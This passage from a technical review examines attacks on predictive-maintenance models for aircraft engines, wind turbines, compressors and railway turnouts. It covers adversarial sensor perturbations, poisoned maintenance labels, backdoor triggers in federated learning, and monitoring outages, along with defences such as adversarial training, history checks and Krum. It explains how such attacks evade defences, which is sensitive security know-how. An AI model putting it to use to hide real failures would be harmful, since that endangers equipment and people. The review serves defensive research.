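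*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) added both iterated attacks with random starting points and a fourth network, a Bi-LSTM, which reads each window forwards and backwards. Its results for the 37 engines, all with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, show how much the attacks' extra computation adds to their effect.

| Model | No attack | One step | Iterated | Random start | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
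| CNN | 7.92 | 18.35 | 31.23 | 40.94 | 45.38 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 13.65 | 26.35 | 37.07 | 42.38 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 11.22 | 25.79 | 36.14 | 40.56 |
| Bi-LSTM | 5.81 | 12.77 | 26.23 | 36.97 | 41.03 |

The abstract gives errors up to 11 times larger, but at the perturbation strength used in the table, the largest increase is about 7.3-fold, for the LSTM. Stronger perturbations increase the error further, and the GRU's RMSE reached 82.89 at $\varepsilon = 1.3$. Changes that large would be much easier to spot.

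### Attacking without the model or the live data

All the results in that table are for an attacker who has the model's parameters. An attacker may not need them, because perturbations computed on one model often work on another, a property called transferability. Mode and Hoque computed iterated perturbations on their CNN and fed them to the GRU, whose RMSE rose from 5.77 to 24.12, almost as high as when the perturbations were computed on the GRU itself.

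*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) tested this kind of attack on vibration recordings from motor bearings in a laboratory. The models classified each tenth of a second of vibration as healthy or as one of three fault types, using 12 summary figures such as the peak and the average strength. The simulated attacker knew which figures the models used and had similar training data, but did not know the type of model, so computed the perturbations on a substitute network.

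The damage varied widely between models. At the strongest setting, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.96 to 0.52 for one statistical classifier. It fell from 1 to 0.83 for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and stayed at 0.99 for a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each sample with similar known ones.

At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, about 70% of the random forest's mistakes were false alarms. It labelled 498 of 658 healthy samples as having a damaged ball, but called only 3 of 3,693 faulty samples healthy. Most of its other mistakes confused one fault with another, as did most mistakes by two other models, which raised no false alarms. An operator who replaces the whole bearing for any fault would lose little from that confusion. A fall in F1 therefore doesn't measure how much unnecessary work an attack would cause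 or how many failures it would hide.

The other obstacle was live access, because an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each window must read the current data and finish the calculation before the model uses that data. Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, removed this requirement for C-MAPSS engines with a universal perturbation, meaning the same change can be added to any window. They designed it to raise predictions because they considered a missed failure much more dangerous than early maintenance. No reading changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

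The attack counted as successful when the predicted remaining life was more than 10% above the true value. Without any attack, the LSTM already overestimated 28% of samples by that much, and the GRU 21%. The attack raised these rates to 87% and 82%. A perturbation computed on the GRU worked almost as well on the LSTM, making it overestimate 85% of samples.

### Wind turbines, a factory fan and railway turnouts

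Studies closer to working infrastructure mostly use simpler attacks. In *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict a fault 30 minutes ahead, using 11 months of records from one 3-megawatt offshore turbine near southern Ireland. They falsified only the wind speed, multiplying it by 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8 in 40% of the test data, either in short stretches or as single spikes.

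At the highest setting, recall for an LSTM, a type of neural network, fell from 0.94 to 0.80, while recall for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell only from almost 1 to 0.96. Faults made up 1.1% of the original records, so Tusher and colleagues generated artificial fault records to balance the data. Their scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how many extra alarms a wind farm should expect.

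An attacker can also change the readings by interfering with the machine rather than the data system. Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, tested this on one of ten centrifugal ventilators at a fibre factory in Xanthi, Greece. During scheduled downtime, they made five kinds of mechanical change, including misaligning a sensor, loosening mounting bolts and unbalancing the rotor. They then ran four neural networks that diagnose faults from signals such as vibration, and found that even minor disturbances could greatly reduce diagnostic accuracy. They measured harm by a model's average confidence in its wrong diagnoses, because a confident error is more likely to stop the production line.

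These changes imitate ordinary maintenance mistakes, and a loose bolt could result from sabotage or haste. This makes the attack realistic but "false alarm" harder to define. A misaligned sensor on a healthy fan causes a false alarm, but an unbalanced rotor is a real mechanical problem. If the model classifies the imbalance as bearing damage, the diagnosis is wrong, but the fan still needs inspection.

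A railway turnout is the movable section of track that directs a train from one track to another. Its motor draws a characteristic current each time it moves the rails, and friction or an obstruction changes that pattern. Replacing a worn turnout's current record with an old healthy one would hide the coming failure, while adding signs of friction to a healthy turnout's record would send out a repair crew unnecessarily. Both attacks require the same access. Hiding a failure could be easier to prepare, since the attacker can reuse convincing healthy records from the turnout's own past.

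### Toward failure or away from it

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how far an attacker could shift predictions in each direction. For a Bi-LSTM trained on FD001, it calculated a median possible shift of 67.0 cycles toward failure and only 8.8 cycles away from it.

These two shifts would affect the airline very differently. Suppose its model is otherwise exact, so that without an attack the airline orders a part when 30 cycles remain and installs it 20 flights later, with 10 cycles unused. If an attacker lowers every prediction by 67 cycles, the airline orders when 97 cycles remain and wastes 77. If the attacker raises every prediction by 8.8, the airline orders when 21 cycles remain and installs the part one cycle before the engine would have failed. The safety margin is barely enough to prevent a breakdown under the typical failure-masking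 attack. An airline with a smaller margin, or with a model that already overestimated remaining life by 2 cycles, would have a breakdown.

On this model, false-alarm attacks are much easier than failure-masking attacks. However, the median does not reflect that for engines with fewer than 25 cycles left, the attacker could still obtain a recommendation of no action in 22.1% of windows.

Other C-MAPSS experiments found the opposite. Basak and colleagues raised most predictions, and the false data in the 2019 study made a worn engine look healthy. Different definitions of success explain part of the difference. An upward shift of 8.8 cycles exceeds Basak and colleagues' 10% limit for any engine with fewer than 88 cycles left, so an attack can often succeed by their standard while moving each prediction only a little. However, their perturbation also raised the LSTM's average error from 15%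 to 48% of the true remaining life, which the definition doesn't explain.

The cap on remaining life probably matters more. Arunkumar and colleagues trained their model on labels capped at 125 cycles, so a prediction near 125 for a healthy engine can fall by more than 100 cycles but can rise by almost none. C-MAPSS test records also stop before failure, so they contain relatively few readings from nearly worn-out engines, whose predictions have the most room to rise. The networks that Mode and Hoque attacked gave predictions as high as 250, so they were not capped at 125. Basak and colleagues began with the same LSTM and GRU models.

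The attacker's objective also affects the direction of the error. Basak and colleagues optimised a universal perturbation to produce overestimates. Arunkumar and colleagues also computed one with the same method, but maximised the squared error without specifying a direction. Their perturbation moved predictions by 65.3 cycles on average and turned 70.2% of healthy windows into false alarms.

Even within C-MAPSS, the result does not carry over well to the more varied FD004 subset, where the universal perturbation raised the RMSE only from 14.9 to 19.5 and caused false alarms in 4.9% of healthy windows. An operator can't infer from FD001 which attack is easier on a compressor or a turbine. It is sensible to measure how far an attack can shift the prediction in each direction on the operator's own model, with separate measurements for components near the maintenance threshold.

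### How realistic the altered readings are

Most of these studies limit how far a reading may move and call the resulting attack stealthy. Mode and colleagues required each false value to stay within the sensor's normal range, which an attacker could find in the manufacturer's data sheet. This defeats an alarm that looks only for impossible values, but a value within the sensor's range can still be implausible for that machine at that moment.

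The size limits are also hard to compare. For a temperature that stays near 1,400 degrees and rises by only 60 over an engine's life, a 0.05% change is 0.7 degrees, or more than 1% of that rise. At the other extreme, Kundu and colleagues describe perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ as stealthy, and they plot the readings on a scale from 0 to 0.8. If $\varepsilon$ refers to that scale, the one-step attack moves each reading by more than a third of the plotted range. Basak and colleagues used a limit 30 times smaller, so their results are better evidence about attacks that staff would overlook.

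Readings also depend on one another. If a turbine reports a wind speed 1.8 times the true value while its power output and rotor speed stay the same, the combination makes little physical sense. Tusher and colleagues list a mismatch between wind speed and power as a sign of a fault, so a crude falsification could look like a turbine fault. To avoid this, an attacker would have to change several channels consistently.

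The bearing study's perturbations alter 12 summary figures separately, but all 12 come from the same vibration signal. The crest factor, for example, is the peak divided by the root-mean-square strength, so the three values can't all be chosen freely. Some of the altered combinations may not match any possible vibration, so an attacker could use them only by altering the data after the signal is converted, as with the German railway's sound sensors.

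These experiments differ from practice most in the access they assume an attacker has. In their engine studies, Mode, Hoque and their colleagues assume that someone has attached a malicious device to the aircraft's internal data network. They cite a US government alert that such a device could feed false data into some aircraft systems, but they did not test this on an aircraft. The 2019 attack changes three sensors and requires no model, while the computed attacks generally change all 14 useful channels. With transferred or universal perturbations, the attacker needs less knowledge but still needs a way to write to the data.

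The studies that used field data instead of simulated engines are too small to settle the matter. Tusher and colleagues covered one turbine, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues covered one ventilator, and Arunkumar and colleagues had two failure episodes for testing in the MetroPT-3 compressor data. The experiments do show that these models can respond strongly to small changes in their input, but none of the studies measured how often an outsider could make those changes to a working installation.

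### Adversarial training, and what happens when the attacker adapts

In adversarial training, developers perturb sensor readings, label them with the correct remaining life, and add them to the training data. The model learns to give nearly the same prediction with or without the perturbation. Kundu and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial training and a variant that also approximates the model's internal weights, and reported robustness gains of up to 54-fold.

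That figure refers to the error an attack adds. In the best case, an iterated attack added 20.12 cycles to the CNN's RMSE before the defence and 0.37 after it. The CNN's RMSE was already 7.92 cycles without an attack, so the total error under attack fell from about 28 cycles to about 8, which is still a large improvement at a little over threefold. The defence barely reduced accuracy on clean data, where the RMSE rose from 7.92 to 8.08. Ordinary adversarial training did nearly as well, leaving 0.54 cycles of added error in the same case.

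The weakness is that Kundu and colleagues tested the defended models with the same four attack methods they had used to create the training examples. They varied the strength of the perturbations but did not show how well the models would withstand an attacker who takes the defence into account.

Arunkumar and colleagues ran that harder test on their own adversarially trained model. The table shows the share of healthy windows that each attack turned into false alarms, first with the fixed universal perturbation and then with an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

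| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | not applicable |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Detector for statistically unusual readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Human review when the model is uncertain | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Check against the engine's own history | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Adversarial training seems to have almost stopped the fixed attack, but under the adaptive attack nearly half of the healthy windows still produced false alarms. The detector, which had been perfect in the first test, did slightly worse. Arunkumar and colleagues designed the history check themselves, so an independent test would be more persuasive, but the other defences failed regardless of how well the history check works.

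Adversarial training is still useful against attackers who reuse a published or transferred perturbation. In the wind-turbine study, adversarially trained XGBoost lost almost no performance under false data. Tusher and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal readings and passes its reconstruction to the LSTM. This raised accuracy under their most severe mixed attack from 0.80 to 0.89 compared with the LSTM alone. However, it lowered accuracy on clean data from 0.94 to 0.90, a loss the operator would face every day, even without an attack.

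To counter physical interference, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues retrained only the final stage of their network on labelled recordings of the tampered fan. This too prepares the model for kinds of interference that its developers have thought of.

### Checking a prediction against the component's own history

The history check relies on parts not repairing themselves. Between repairs, true remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. A sudden jump in the prediction therefore points to a false reading or a model error.

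The monitor that Arunkumar and colleagues built keeps the last 30 predictions it accepted for each engine. It subtracts the cycles that have passed since each prediction, then takes the median. For example, a prediction of 60 remaining cycles made ten cycles ago implies 50 now. If the median were also 50 and the monitor allowed a difference of 20 cycles, it would accept a new prediction of 45 but send one of 15 or 85 to a human planner. The planner would still have to find out whether the cause was an attack, a broken sensor or real sudden damage.

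A fixed-range alarm that accepts any prediction between 0 and 125 cycles misses an attack that raises a failing engine's prediction from 20 to 100, because 100 is a normal value for some other engine. On FD001, the history check prevented an attacker who altered a single window from getting a recommendation of no action for any engine close to failure. With the fixed range, the attacker could do this in 15.1% of such windows.

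The tolerance determines how much work the check creates and how far an attacker can shift the prediction unnoticed. The operator chooses an acceptable share of false warnings, and the designers set the tolerance from records of healthy operation. When the target was at most 5% false warnings, the check sent 2.7% of clean FD001 windows to a planner. But a tolerance of 20 cycles would let through the 8.8-cycle shift that used up almost all of the airline's margin. The safety margin in the maintenance schedule therefore has to cover any shift that the check lets through.

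On the Porto compressor data, the check reduced the share of healthy windows in which an attacker could trigger a false alarm from 99.8% to 10.4%. The share of windows close to failure in which an attacker could hide the problem fell less, from 50.0% to 18.3%. The tolerance there was 2.5 days, longer than the two-day limit for urgent maintenance it was supposed to protect. Setting the tolerance with the study's statistical guarantee would have required at least 19 machine histories, and the data had two.

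Long attacks are harder to stop. When the false data continued for the rest of an engine's recorded life and the attacker adapted to the check, 63.8% of healthy windows still produced false alarms. The monitor compares new predictions with earlier ones, which become unreliable during a long attack. Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating this reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles, which lowered the false-alarm rate to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5%, slightly worse than with no inspections, because the reference had become too old to reflect the engine's current condition.

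The same approach suits a turnout, whose monitor can compare each movement with that turnout's earlier movements instead of an average for the whole railway. This allows for differences between motors, although cold weather or fresh lubrication can also change the current. When a mechanic fits a new part, remaining life really does jump, and the old history no longer applies. The monitor must then accept the higher prediction and start a new history, so it relies on the maintenance record being correct. Anyone who can enter a repair that never happened can make a sudden rise in a worn part's predicted life look legitimate.

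## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A false repair entry that misleads the current monitor can also poison the next model, because that model's training labels come from the maintenance records. The resulting errors can continue long after the attacker has lost access.

### Why maintenance models are exposed

Failure labels are scarce, so each one matters a great deal. The synthetic machine-tool data used in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) contain 10,000 records, of which 46 are tool-wear failures. An attacker who changed ten labels, 0.1% of the total, could hide more than a fifth of those failures.

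Mechanics and planners often write the records behind these labels during or after a job, and do so inconsistently. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, processed 16,316 records from 280 wind turbines. Some records had no code for the repaired system, and others had a code that did not match the written description. A large language model changed the maintenance type, such as "corrective" or "inspection", in 24.5% of the records. The researchers checked 174 of these changes against the original text and approved only 113. Of all the records, 21% had too little information to identify a failure mode. With so many accidental errors, a deliberately false entry would be hard to detect.

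Vehicle fleets have similar problems. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) lists log entries with the wrong kind of vehicle identifier, which breaks the link between a repair and its vehicle, and entries that record tests of the monitoring system as maintenance.

Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026) used a stricter labelling rule in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, a study of 72 machines in nine factories. They accepted a failure only if two of three sources supported it: the operator's log, the machine controller's fault codes and the maintenance records. One false maintenance record therefore cannot create a failure by itself. But a false failure that passes this check affects many examples, because the model looks up to 30 days ahead and receives a new window of data every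 hour. A single isolated failure determines the labels of up to 720 windows.

Attackers can also poison a model when it retrains in the field. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, tested a vibration monitor on a cooling fan. To handle machines with several operating modes, the monitor adds a new "normal" pattern whenever the vibration changes during on-site training. The researchers exploited this by interfering with the sensor during training so that a healthy fan appeared to vibrate abnormally. The monitor learned the false pattern as a second kind of normal and afterwards classified real abnormal vibration as normal. The attack requires access near the sensor and a user who checks neither the readings nor the training, but it worked on physical equipment.

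### How three labels can hide ten failures

Suppose an operator has 1,000 past records from its compressors, ten of which preceded a failure. The oil was hot in 40 records, including all ten that preceded a failure. A simple model that learns one failure rate for hot oil and another for normal oil estimates the risk with hot oil as

$$\frac{10}{40} = 25\%.$$

The operator inspects a compressor when the risk is 20% or more, so hot oil always raises an alert. On these records, this rule produces 10 correct warnings and 30 false alarms.

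Now suppose an attacker relabels three of the ten failures as healthy, changing 0.3% of the labels. The estimated risk falls to 7/40, or 17.5%, and the retrained model never raises an alert, so it misses all ten failures it previously caught. Its accuracy against the true labels still rises from 97% to 99%, because the 30 false alarms also disappear.

Causing false alarms takes more work here. An attacker would have to relabel 192 of the 960 normal-oil records as failures to raise the estimated risk with normal oil to 20%. If the developers give failures extra weight to make up for their rarity, false alarms become easier to cause and failures harder to hide. For example, if each failure counts 100 times and the operator acts at an estimated risk of 50%, ten false failure labels are enough to raise an alert for every compressor with normal oil, and a single remaining failure label keeps the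 estimated risk with hot oil at 72%. Neural networks don't keep separate counts like this, so the numbers would differ, but they too have few failures to learn from.

### When replacements become training labels

Acting on the model's own alerts can also lead to wrong labels. Suppose the original compressor model raises alerts for another 40 machines with hot oil. Only ten would have failed, but the operator replaces the parts in all 40. Nobody can then observe how long the parts in the other 30 would have lasted, so unless a workshop examines them, there is no evidence that those alerts were false.

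The next model's risk estimate depends on how staff record the work. If they enter every replacement as a confirmed fault, the combined data show 50 failures in 80 hot-oil records, and the estimated risk rises from 25% to 62.5%. If they count only breakdowns, the data show ten failures in 80 records, the estimated risk falls to 12.5%, and the model stops warning about a fault that its own warnings had prevented. A false-alarm attack lasting a few weeks could therefore affect later models long after the readings have returned to normal.

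This feedback loop is inferred. None of the studies discussed here measured it, though some of its steps have support. Poland and colleagues note that working fleets yield few complete histories up to failure. Malyi and colleagues point out that replacing a component does not by itself show what condition it was in, and their records include recommended or planned work as well as finished jobs. The two-of-three rule would block some false faults, but it would fail if one employee logged the model's alert as a fault and another recorded the replacement, because both entries would come from the same wrong prediction.

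### Lower accuracy everywhere, or a hidden rule

Attackers usually poison training data either to make a model worse in general or to produce a particular behaviour on some inputs, according to *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025). They can pursue the first aim by changing labels indiscriminately and the second by planting a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes how to plant one using training samples that carry a chosen pattern, or key. In a maintenance model, the key might be an unusual reading from one sensor. The model predicts normally until that reading appears, then reports that a failing part is healthy.

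An attacker using a backdoor normally needs access both to the training and to the readings at prediction time, where the trigger pattern has to appear. An attacker who can already alter readings might still want a backdoor, because it can teach the model to treat the trigger as a sign of perfect health. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, computed perturbations typically moved predictions away from failure by only 8.8 cycles.

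*General contamination.* In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues show that some models tolerate little bad data. They trained 11 anomaly detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. These detectors learn only from normal operation and flag whatever differs from it. The researchers added recordings of cyberattacks to the normal data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original training set, and kept the test data clean. The table gives F1 scores for five of the detectors. For the last two, it gives the lowest score under any amount or type of contamination.

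| Detector | Clean training data | Contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.874 | 0.305 (1% random) |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.848 | 0.335 (1% random) |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.440 (1% random) |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.813 | about 0.77 (worst case) |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.733 (worst case) |

Poisoning most affected the detectors that compare a reading with its closest neighbours, because a few poisoned examples in the training data make similar attacks look normal later. PCA and the isolation forest, which summarise the data more broadly, changed little. Neither was a good detector, though, and the isolation forest missed about 42% of attack readings even with clean training data. Adding modest random noise to normal readings hardly affected any of the models.

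The same mechanism could affect a maintenance model that learns only from normal operation. A model trained on the first month of the MetroPT-3 compressor data has to learn this way, and if that month contained an unreported air leak, the model would learn the leak as normal. The amounts don't carry over directly, because Ozbek and colleagues tested for cyberattacks, which look different from gradual wear. They also set each detector's alarm threshold with clean, labelled data, which a maintenance operator with corrupted records may not have.

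Jean and Kuniyilh (May 2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated overvoltages and voltage drops on a standard 123-node model of an electricity distribution network. They used a neural network to add a small trigger to some fault-free training examples and kept the correct label, "no fault". The fault detector learned to associate the trigger with normal operation, so it classified a real fault as normal when the trigger was added.

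In Jean and Kuniyilh's tests, the attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned, the smallest share they tried, and worked better with larger shares. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned model had an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a clean model. They plot the results for inputs with the trigger but give no overall success rate.

Every label was true, so checking labels against repair records would not reveal this kind of poisoning. A voltage fault is already present when the model examines the data, but a bearing may wear for weeks, giving the model many chances to raise an alert. The attacker would have to keep adding the trigger throughout that time. Poisoning 10% of the data also requires far more access than changing a few work orders.

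### Training one model across several operators

An airline sees few engine failures of its own and would benefit from its competitors' data, but airlines treat those data as commercially sensitive. Federated learning lets them train a common model while each keeps its sensor data. One round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to every operator.
2. Each operator trains its copy briefly on its own engines.
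3. Each operator sends back an update, the list of changes that the training made to the model's parameters.
4. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

In standard federated averaging, the server takes a mean weighted by the amount of data each operator holds:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta_k.$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at round $t$, $\delta_k$ is the update from operator $k$, $n_k$ is that operator's number of training samples, and $n$ is the total across all $N$ operators. The server never receives the sensor data or the labels, so it cannot check whether an operator trained honestly.

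Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (August 2026), tested what one or two dishonest operators could do. They divided C-MAPSS engines among four simulated operators, with 50 engines each. Two operators held engines from FD001, which has one fault mode, and two held engines from FD003, which has two. The model predicted remaining useful life and, separately, whether 30 or fewer cycles remained. Training ran for 50 rounds.

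In the simplest of the five attacks, one operator swapped the labels "close to failure" and "healthy" before training. In two gradient-scaling attacks, one operator trained honestly but multiplied its update by −2 or −10 before sending it. In the fourth attack, two of the four operators multiplied their updates by −10. The fifth was the backdoor.

The researchers tried standard averaging and three other rules for combining the operators' updates. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. A coordinate median takes the middle value for each parameter. With four operators, both rules average the two middle values, so their results are identical. Krum selects one operator's entire update. The table gives the mean RMSE in cycles over five runs, and the bottom row gives the backdoor's success rate.

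| Attack | Standard averaging | Trimmed mean or median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| Swapped labels | 28.70 | 21.71 | 23.81 |
| Update × −2 | 73.60 | 25.26 | 23.81 |
| Update × −10 | 84.03 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| Two operators × −10 | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| Backdoor | 16.86 | 17.35 | 19.61 |
| Backdoor success rate | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |

### The conspicuous attack and the hidden one

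Gradient scaling works by outvoting the honest operators. If all four had equal amounts of data and computed the same update $\delta$, and one multiplied it by −10, the average would be

$$\frac{3\delta - 10\delta}{4} = -1.75\,\delta,$$

so the model would move in the wrong direction. In the experiment, this raised the error about fivefold, which anyone who tested the model before using it would notice. The attack could deprive the operators of a usable new model, but it is a poor way to hide a failing engine.

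In one experiment, a dishonest operator planted a backdoor by altering 30% of its own data windows. It replaced the last reading from one compressor temperature sensor with an unusually low value, relabelled those windows as having at least 125 cycles left and no imminent fault, and then trained as usual. The backdoor barely changed the model's error. But when the researchers added the same low reading to test windows from engines close to failure, the model classified 94.9% of them as not close to failure.

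Mitra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in RMSE between the poisoned and unpoisoned models on clean data. With only five runs, their test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have found a difference at the usual 5% level. The effect sizes are more convincing. The backdoor added 0.27 cycles to the error on clean data, well below the normal variation between runs. The F1 score for imminent faults fell from 0.891 on clean data to 0.093 with the trigger. An operator could expose the attack by testing with the trigger, but would first have to guess what it was.

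The 94.9% applies to single windows, but a maintenance planner sees a series of them. The airline that orders a part at 30 remaining cycles and needs 20 flights' notice has 11 chances to be warned in time, from 30 remaining cycles down to 20. If each warning had an independent 94.9% chance of being masked, the attacker would hide all 11 about 56% of the time. Neighbouring windows are similar, so the real figure might be higher. However, a trigger in one cycle also appears earlier in the windows that follow, and the model was trained only on triggers in the last position.

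### How Krum chooses an update

Krum assumes that honest operators send similar updates. The server first decides how many dishonest operators, $f$, it wants to tolerate. For each update, it measures the squared distance to every other update and adds up the $N-f-2$ smallest distances:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k} \lVert \delta_k - \delta_j \rVert^2.$$

The set $\mathcal{N}_k$ contains the nearest neighbours of update $k$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With four operators and $f=1$, each update's score is the distance to its nearest neighbour.

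Suppose the model has one parameter and the four updates are 1.0, 1.2, 1.7 and −10. The scores are 0.04, 0.04, 0.25 and 121. The first two tie, and the server uses one of them. The update of −10 has no influence, whereas it would have pulled an ordinary average down to about −1.5.

Krum cut the backdoor's success rate from 94.9% to 6.4%, and to zero in two of the five runs. This suggests that the low temperature reading seldom fools a model that has not learned the hidden rule. With six operators, one attacker had less influence, so the success rate under standard averaging was 45.8%. Krum cut it to 3.4%. On the harder FD002 and FD004 engines, again with four operators, the success rate was 99.9% under standard averaging and 16.1% under Krum. The trimmed mean and the median barely helped on these engines, leaving it at 92.6%.

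The protection reduces accuracy because Krum discards three of the four updates in every round. Without an attack, its error was 18.65 cycles, against 16.59 for standard averaging. Operators who trained alone had an average error of 17.92 cycles on the same test engines, so the joint model with Krum was slightly worse than the models they trained alone. Krum was also unreliable against the other attacks. In four of five runs, the error was near 19 cycles, but in one it was about 41 because the server selected an honest operator's update that suited the other engines badly.

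The result with two attackers is weaker than it looks. Krum's theoretical guarantee requires at least $2f+3$ operators, which is five for a single attacker, and even the main experiment had only four. The two attackers also computed their updates separately. If they had sent identical updates, the distance between them would have been zero, giving both attackers the lowest possible score with four operators.

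### The combined defence and adaptive attackers

Mitra and colleagues then combined Krum with personalised models. Operators shared the layers that produce the model's internal description of an engine, but each kept its own final layers, which turn that description into predictions. This suits operators whose engines fail in different ways, and without an attack it lowered the error to 15.02 cycles. Personalisation alone was an unreliable defence. The backdoor still succeeded in 63.3% of cases at the honest operators because the poison was in the shared layers, and its success rate ranged from 14% to 100% across runs.

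When Krum selected the update for the shared layers, the attack's success rate fell to 2.8%, but the error under attack was 17.63 cycles, about 1.8 more than with personalisation alone. Whether combining Krum with personalisation protects better than Krum alone is less clear. The combination's attack success rate was 4.2% with six operators, compared with 3.4% for Krum alone, and 14.7% on the harder engines, compared with 16.1%.

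All these figures are for an attacker who ignores the defence. The Mitra study used one fixed trigger, and the poisoned update differed enough from the honest ones for Krum to reject it. An attacker who knew about Krum could try to make the poisoned update resemble an honest one. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues that did this by poisoning only a few layers of a model. The attack had a success rate of up to 97% and got past a variant of Krum, the trimmed mean and another defence. Mitra and colleagues therefore do not claim that Krum or the combined defence would stop an adaptive attacker. They also did not check the trigger against readings from real engines, so it is unknown whether such a sudden drop in temperature would look plausible or prompt someone to inspect the sensor.

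## Making the maintenance service unavailable

Stopping the predictions takes less preparation than planting a backdoor, because an attacker can cut a link or wipe a server without knowing anything about the model. Attacks have interrupted the monitoring of wind farms and water systems, in one case as a side effect of an attack on another target. The harm depends largely on how long the outage lasts compared with how far ahead of a failure the model normally gives a warning.

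### How predictions stop

| What fails | Effect on predictions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or site controller | No new readings from one machine or site | Attack on Polish wind and solar farms |
| Communication link | Readings never leave the site | Attack on a satellite network used by wind turbines |
| Maintenance firm's servers | No predictions for any machine the firm looks after | Attack on a wind-turbine maintenance firm |
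| Vendor's cloud | Many customers lose the service at once | Attack on a supplier of water monitoring |
| Stored data or models | Service cannot restart without backups | Data-wiping malware on industrial computers |
| Speed of the model | Predictions arrive too late | Tests on other machine-learning systems only |

Everything in the table except the slow model has happened to real industrial or monitoring systems, though not necessarily to a prediction model. No published experiment appears to have made a predictive-maintenance model unavailable. Mode and colleagues, for example, falsified the readings but kept the service running.

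The causes also differ in how much lasting damage they do. When someone floods a server with requests, predictions resume soon after the flood stops. If attackers encrypt the server for ransom, the operator needs a clean copy of its files to restore it. Deleted failure records may be impossible to replace, because an operator may have waited years to collect ten of them.

### Warning time against outage length

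Suppose a model normally raises an alert 30 days before a gearbox fails, and the operator needs 10 days to get the part and a crew. The alert can arrive up to 20 days late without causing a missed failure. If the model gives $W$ days of warning, the operator needs $N$ days of notice and the outage lasts $D$ days, then the operator gets no timely warning of failures due within a period of

$$M = \max\left(0,\; D - (W - N)\right) \text{ days}.$$

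For a two-day outage, $M$ is zero. In the worst case, an alert is due just as the service stops, so it arrives two days late, with 28 days left instead of 30.

A six-week outage lasts 42 days, so $M$ is 22. Before the outage, the model had raised an alert for any gearbox due to fail in the first 30 days. A gearbox due to fail between day 30 and day 42 breaks down without warning. If it is due to fail between day 42 and day 52, the alert comes when the service returns, which leaves less than 10 days to act. An operator that averages one gearbox failure every ten days should expect about two missed failures. This assumes that planners kept a copy of the earlier alerts. If the only copy was on the unavailable server, they also lose any alerts they had not yet acted on.

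A two-day outage is much worse for a model that gives short warnings. The Porto metro needs two hours to take a train off the tracks. If its model gave four hours' warning, a two-day outage would mean that failures within a 46-hour period got no timely alert. Warning times also vary between failures of the same part. A gearbox that deteriorates fast might show signs only 11 days ahead, which leaves one day to spare, so a two-day outage could prevent a timely alert. Operators should therefore plan around the shortest warnings in their own records.

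An attacker who can read the predictions could start the outage just before an alert is due. But by the same calculation, if alerts come 30 days before a failure, the attacker would have to keep the service down for more than 20 days while staff tried to restore it.

### Outages in wind power and rail, 2022

On 24 February 2022, at almost the same time as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite disrupted around 30,000 terminals across Europe. It cut remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, made by the German company Enercon (Reuters, *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines*, 2022), although Enercon was not the target.

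Enercon said in a statement, republished by Evwind as *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, that the turbines were never at risk and that grid operators could still control them. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, but Enercon's service teams could no longer monitor them remotely, so the company asked owners to report faults themselves. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off on 22 March, 26 days into the outage. By 19 April, 54 days into the outage, Enercon had reconnected over 95% of the turbines, replacing damaged hardware in some and moving others to mobile networks.

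With the gearbox model's 30-day warning, a turbine reconnected on day 26 would have had a six-day period in which any failure would have come without timely warning. For a turbine reconnected on day 54, the period would have been 34 days. Enercon's account of the recovery does not mention machine learning or any failure that staff missed because of the outage.

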